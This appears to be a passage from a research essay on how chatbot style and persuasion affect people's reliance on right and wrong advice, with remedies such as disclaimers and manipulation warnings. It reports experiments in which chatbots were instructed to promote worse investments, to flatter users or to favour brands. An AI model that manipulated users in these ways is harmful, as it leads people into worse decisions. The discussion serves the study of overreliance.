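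The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If giving up a right answer does four times as much harm as gaining one does good, the pull has no net effect at q = 0.8 and is harmful below that. This could apply when a chatbot talks someone out of seeing a doctor. With more than two options, the person and the model can also both be wrong, and switching from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy.

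Style may also have a larger effect when the advice is wrong, perhaps because wrong advice has fewer good reasons behind it and depends more on presentation. The accuracy change is then q times the extra switching to right advice, minus (1 − q) times the extra switching to wrong advice. The table shows invented cases, all in percentage points.

| Extra switching to right advice | Extra switching to wrong advice | Change in discrimination | Change in accuracy at q = 0.8 | Change in accuracy at q = 0.4 |
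|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | +6 | −2 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | +1 | −7 |
| 2 | 18 | −16 | −2 | −10 |
| 15 | 5 | +10 | +11 | +3 |

In the second row, people become much worse at telling right advice from wrong, yet their accuracy rises slightly at q = 0.8. A researcher who reported only accuracy would miss the problem. Experiments so far suggest that warm tone and explanations each increase reliance on right and wrong advice about equally, though the estimates are imprecise.

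### A chatbot that promoted good and bad investments

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured how strongly a chatbot can influence people to make right and wrong choices when they have money at stake. Participants first decided how many of their 100 units of play money to invest in an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first was better for people who invested up to 66 units per period, and the second was better for those who invested more, regardless of how the market moved.

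Some participants chose without advice. Others talked to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers instructed to promote one of the two providers at random. In a third arrangement, the chatbot supposedly belonged to the participant's bank, and participants knew the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. Human advisors also earned a bonus if the participant chose the provider they were promoting. The table shows how many people chose the better provider.

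| Advice | Better provider promoted | Worse provider promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on its instructions. The figures for professional advisors are less certain because only 200 investors received their advice, compared with 600 in each of the other three conditions.

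If no one moved away from the promoted provider, these percentages imply that the two chatbots together won over roughly 69% of the people who would otherwise have chosen badly and 45% of those who would have chosen well. The untrained human advisors won over about 45% and 23%. The chatbots' advantage was about 23 points for right advice and 22 for wrong advice, close to the equal effect that the simple formula assumes. The researchers ran the conditions on different days, so the groups may have differed slightly, but adjusting for participants' backgrounds changed the main results little.

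From the same figures, we can calculate that the neutral chatbot would have to promote the better provider about 55% of the time for investors overall to do as well as they did without advice. The threshold is about 84% for those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% of whom chose well on their own, and about 21% for those who invested less, 28.1% of whom chose well on their own. The same chatbot could therefore help one group and harm the other, as the formula predicts. Some of the first group's success may have been luck, since anyone in it who simply looked for the lower percentage fee would have made the right choice.

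Telling participants about the bank's financial interest did not noticeably weaken its chatbot's influence. They had reason to be suspicious but could not tell which advice to reject, because they did not know which provider would earn the bank its bonus. Satisfaction was also a weak indicator of bad advice. People who used the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

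### Are models more persuasive than people?

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies (17,422 participants) that compared messages from models and people. The average difference in persuasiveness was almost zero, with a Hedges' g of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples, and a positive value here means the models were more persuasive.

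This result compares models with human persuaders, not with no message, so it doesn't show that models fail to persuade. The results behind the average also varied widely between studies, and about three-quarters of that variation seems to come from real differences rather than chance. Models appeared to do better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, but only in an analysis that estimated five effects from 12 results, which is far too few to be reliable.

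Hölbling and colleagues also noticed that the human messages tended to be more vivid and emotional, while the models' messages were more analytical. If the two persuaded people equally well on average, neither style has an obvious advantage. But nobody varied style alone in these comparisons, and the models and people may have used different arguments.

The search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer models have done better against stronger opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British political issues by text with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and earned more if they persuaded well. On a 100-point scale, AI still shifted people's agreement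 with a policy by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so it can change behaviour as well as stated opinions. These results show persuasion but can't show overreliance, because donating and most of the policy questions have no right answer.

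### Is the influence information or style?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways of persuading in an earlier set of experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. The others asked for a particular strategy, such as storytelling, providing facts and evidence, or moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own moral values.

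Instructing models to provide information shifted opinions most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. No other strategy beat the basic instruction by more than 1.37 points. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and talks about personal experiences. This is evidence against the idea that models persuade mainly through emotion. But instructions to tell stories or listen sympathetically may also leave less room for facts, so these results don't show what emotional content does when the facts stay the same.

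Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.30 points. This correlation is across strategies that also differed in other ways.

The debate experiments tested a related idea by limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait as long as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The short, slow replies were 4.2 points less persuasive than the AI's normal ones. By a rough calculation from the reported effects, they kept about 70% of its persuasive power.

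If each claim adds 0.30 points, the lost 4.2 points would correspond to 14 fewer claims. This is plausible, since one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to provide information. The coached debaters made only about 1.6 more claims per conversation, so we would expect them to gain about half a point. They gained one point, which could be due to chance, so their small improvement fits the same explanation. But the restriction changed length, speed and the amount of information together, and any of these could have caused the loss.

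Calling the effect "information" can also be misleading, because the methods that made models more persuasive in 2025 systematically made their claims less accurate. Such methods can raise d while lowering q. If d rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and q falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the gain in accuracy shrinks from 6 points to 3. If q falls to 0.4 instead, accuracy drops by 3 points.

Facts can persuade readers who don't weigh them. Someone who can't check 25 claims about housing policy may still conclude from the number of claims that the writer knows a lot, just as they might from polished prose. For that reader, the number of claims works more like style than evidence. A study could test this by comparing many relevant claims with equally many irrelevant ones, written in the same kind of prose.

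It is also unclear whether style made the investment chatbot more persuasive than the human advisors. Greubel and colleagues searched the conversations for features that could explain the difference. The chatbot mentioned fees somewhat more often (in 90.8% of conversations, compared with 80.5%), but adjusting for the kinds of arguments left its advantage almost unchanged. Its answers were also longer, harder to read and less positive in tone, but adjusting for these and similar measures did not reduce the advantage either.

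The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was. Adjusting for these ratings cut the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2. This doesn't show which qualities of the conversations mattered, because a high rating could reflect good reasons, clear structure or polish. GPT-5 mini was also comparing its own advice with people's and may have favoured its own style, although Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results. Participants also knew whether they were talking to a chatbot, so they may have trusted the advice because it came from one.

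These results suggest that the amount of apparently relevant information matters a great deal and that common measures of wording explain little. None of them shows what percentage of the effect is due to style. To measure that, researchers would need a factorial experiment that varied the style while keeping the claims the same.

### Warnings and visible uncertainty

A remedy for overreliance should reduce how often people follow wrong advice but not how often they follow right advice. A warning that reduces both equally has the opposite effect of a persuasive style, so its d is negative. It leads to more right answers when q is below 0.5 and fewer when q is above 0.5.

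Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies by this standard. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the admission test for American law schools, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was right about half the time. One group saw it unchanged, and the others saw one of these versions:

- The disclaimer version ended with a reminder to check the advice and adapt it to one's own problem.
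- Uncertainty highlighting coloured the words that the model had been less sure to produce.
- The implicit answer gave an argument but left readers to work out which option it supported.

The table includes only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 |
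| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (p = .04), but this was one of 12 such tests and rests on two questions. The same participants also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. In that task, the disclaimer reduced the share of people who moved more than halfway towards the advice from 80% to 74% when the advice was good, and from 61% to 53% when it was bad. Neither change was significant, and together they look like a small drop in reliance on all advice.

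Highlighting reduced reliance on wrong answers to the logic questions by 18 points and on right answers by 14, though the second drop was not significant. If both figures held in a two-option task, highlighting would do more harm than good when the model was right in more than about 56% of its disagreements with the user. The colours showed how predictable each word was, not how likely the answer was to be wrong.

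Making people work can put them off good advice as well as bad. In the jar task, the implicit answer left participants to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Participants found all three altered versions less helpful than the unchanged advice.

Another remedy is for the model to hedge in the first person, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This can improve discrimination only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose that a hedge makes people 20 points less likely to follow an answer, and that the model hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Reliance then falls by 12 points on wrong advice and by 4 points on right advice, so discrimination rises by 8 points. But at q = 0.8, accuracy still falls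 by 0.8 points, because 80% of the advice is right. Hedging this way makes sense when wrong advice is especially harmful, but on other questions the model may need to limit its hedges more closely to wrong answers.

### Warnings during a conversation

Some warnings appear only when something seems wrong. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) built a browser tool that monitors chatbot conversations and uses an animated dog to warn users about manipulative behaviour, such as flattery or favouring a brand. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that behaved in these ways at set points.

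People followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without the tool and 53.7% of the time when it warned them of manipulation as it occurred. When they also had to write a response to each warning, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand had no significant effect. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from any of the weaker versions.

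This 18-point reduction covers only recommendations that involved manipulation. The warnings may also have made people less willing to follow good recommendations in the same conversation. A tool like this also needs an accurate detector, since a false alarm could lead someone to reject sound advice.

The warnings worked, but they did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged any. Participants overall flagged only 4% of the instances of sycophancy and followed the recommendations that came with it 77% of the time. This fits earlier findings on flattery and suggests that users' own reports are poor evidence of whether a friendly style has influenced them.

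General education about risks seems less promising. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either the usual short disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using language models for health questions. The cards lowered trust (d = −0.45), especially when they were specific to health, but overall they did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. People who knew more about AI did become more confident after seeing the cards, while those who disliked effortful thinking became less so.

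Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence rather than decisions, so their experiment can't show whether the cards reduced overreliance. A person who trusts all health advice from chatbots a little less will reject some good advice as well as some bad. The cards might be more useful if they listed the kinds of answers that tend to be wrong, since that would give people a reason to trust some answers less than others.

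### Finding out that the model was wrong

People can learn to rely less on a bad advisor, but usually only after finding out that its advice was wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People who didn't get this feedback followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The 21% is far below the 61% for the students who had been very unsure about the last question.

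Without feedback, users may not gradually notice that a persuasive chatbot is unreliable. Five conversations with a model that was always wrong did not put people off. Jones and colleagues also found conversations much more persuasive than hints that only stated an answer. When people were already confident in their own answers, the model was more persuasive in conversation if it argued for the truth, but this was not the case with hints. Open discussion may therefore give people some chance to notice bad reasoning, though it also gives the model more opportunity to persuade them.

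Feedback also has limits. It teaches people which models to trust, which is different from telling one model's right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who has learned to distrust a model will also reject its correct advice. Many decisions also provide no timely feedback. For example, most people who choose an index fund with high fees will never see how much they would have had with a cheaper one.

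### Plainer wording as a default

Developers could also prevent style from causing overreliance by making chatbots write more plainly. A plain answer can leave out praise, emojis, dramatic adjectives and repetition but keep the reasons, the hedges and connecting words such as "because", so it doesn't have to be terse.

No experiment described here has tested such a default on both right and wrong advice. The restricted AI in the debate experiments is the nearest comparison, though its answers were shorter and slower rather than plainer. Suppose a plain style also kept only 70% of a chatbot's influence, whichever provider it promoted in the investment experiment. If the chatbot promoted the better provider 90% of the time, the share of good choices would fall from about 82% to 76%. If it promoted the better provider only half the time, the share would rise from about 61% to 62%. A less persuasive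 style would therefore noticeably reduce good choices when a model gives mostly good advice to people who need it.

These numbers assume that plain wording only makes advice less persuasive. If it also made errors easier to find, people would reject less of the good advice and more of the bad. Removing a compliment probably doesn't make advice harder to understand, but removing an example or a definition might. Readers of the shortened library story, for instance, answered far fewer factual questions correctly. Plain answers may sometimes need more words than polished ones, for example to explain a technical term.

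It is harder to judge how much comfort people lose when an AI's replies are restricted. People talked to the restricted AI for about as many turns as to the normal one (6.4 compared with 6.5), so short replies did not drive them away, but they were being paid to discuss politics. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people preferred language models to ordinary web searches for emotional companionship, and information about risks did not change this preference. Someone who writes to a chatbot because they are lonely may get little from a dry answer, even if it is correct.

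A developer could keep the kind words but state the recommendation plainly. For example, a chatbot could tell a worried man that it is sorry he is in pain, then state separately what he should do, why, and how sure it is. It is uncertain whether this would protect him from overreliance, because warmth at the start of an answer may affect how he reads the rest. An experiment could compare this format with answers that are warm throughout and answers with no warm wording, using correct and incorrect versions of the same advice. It should also test how well people understood the advice and ask whether they would want to use the chatbot again.
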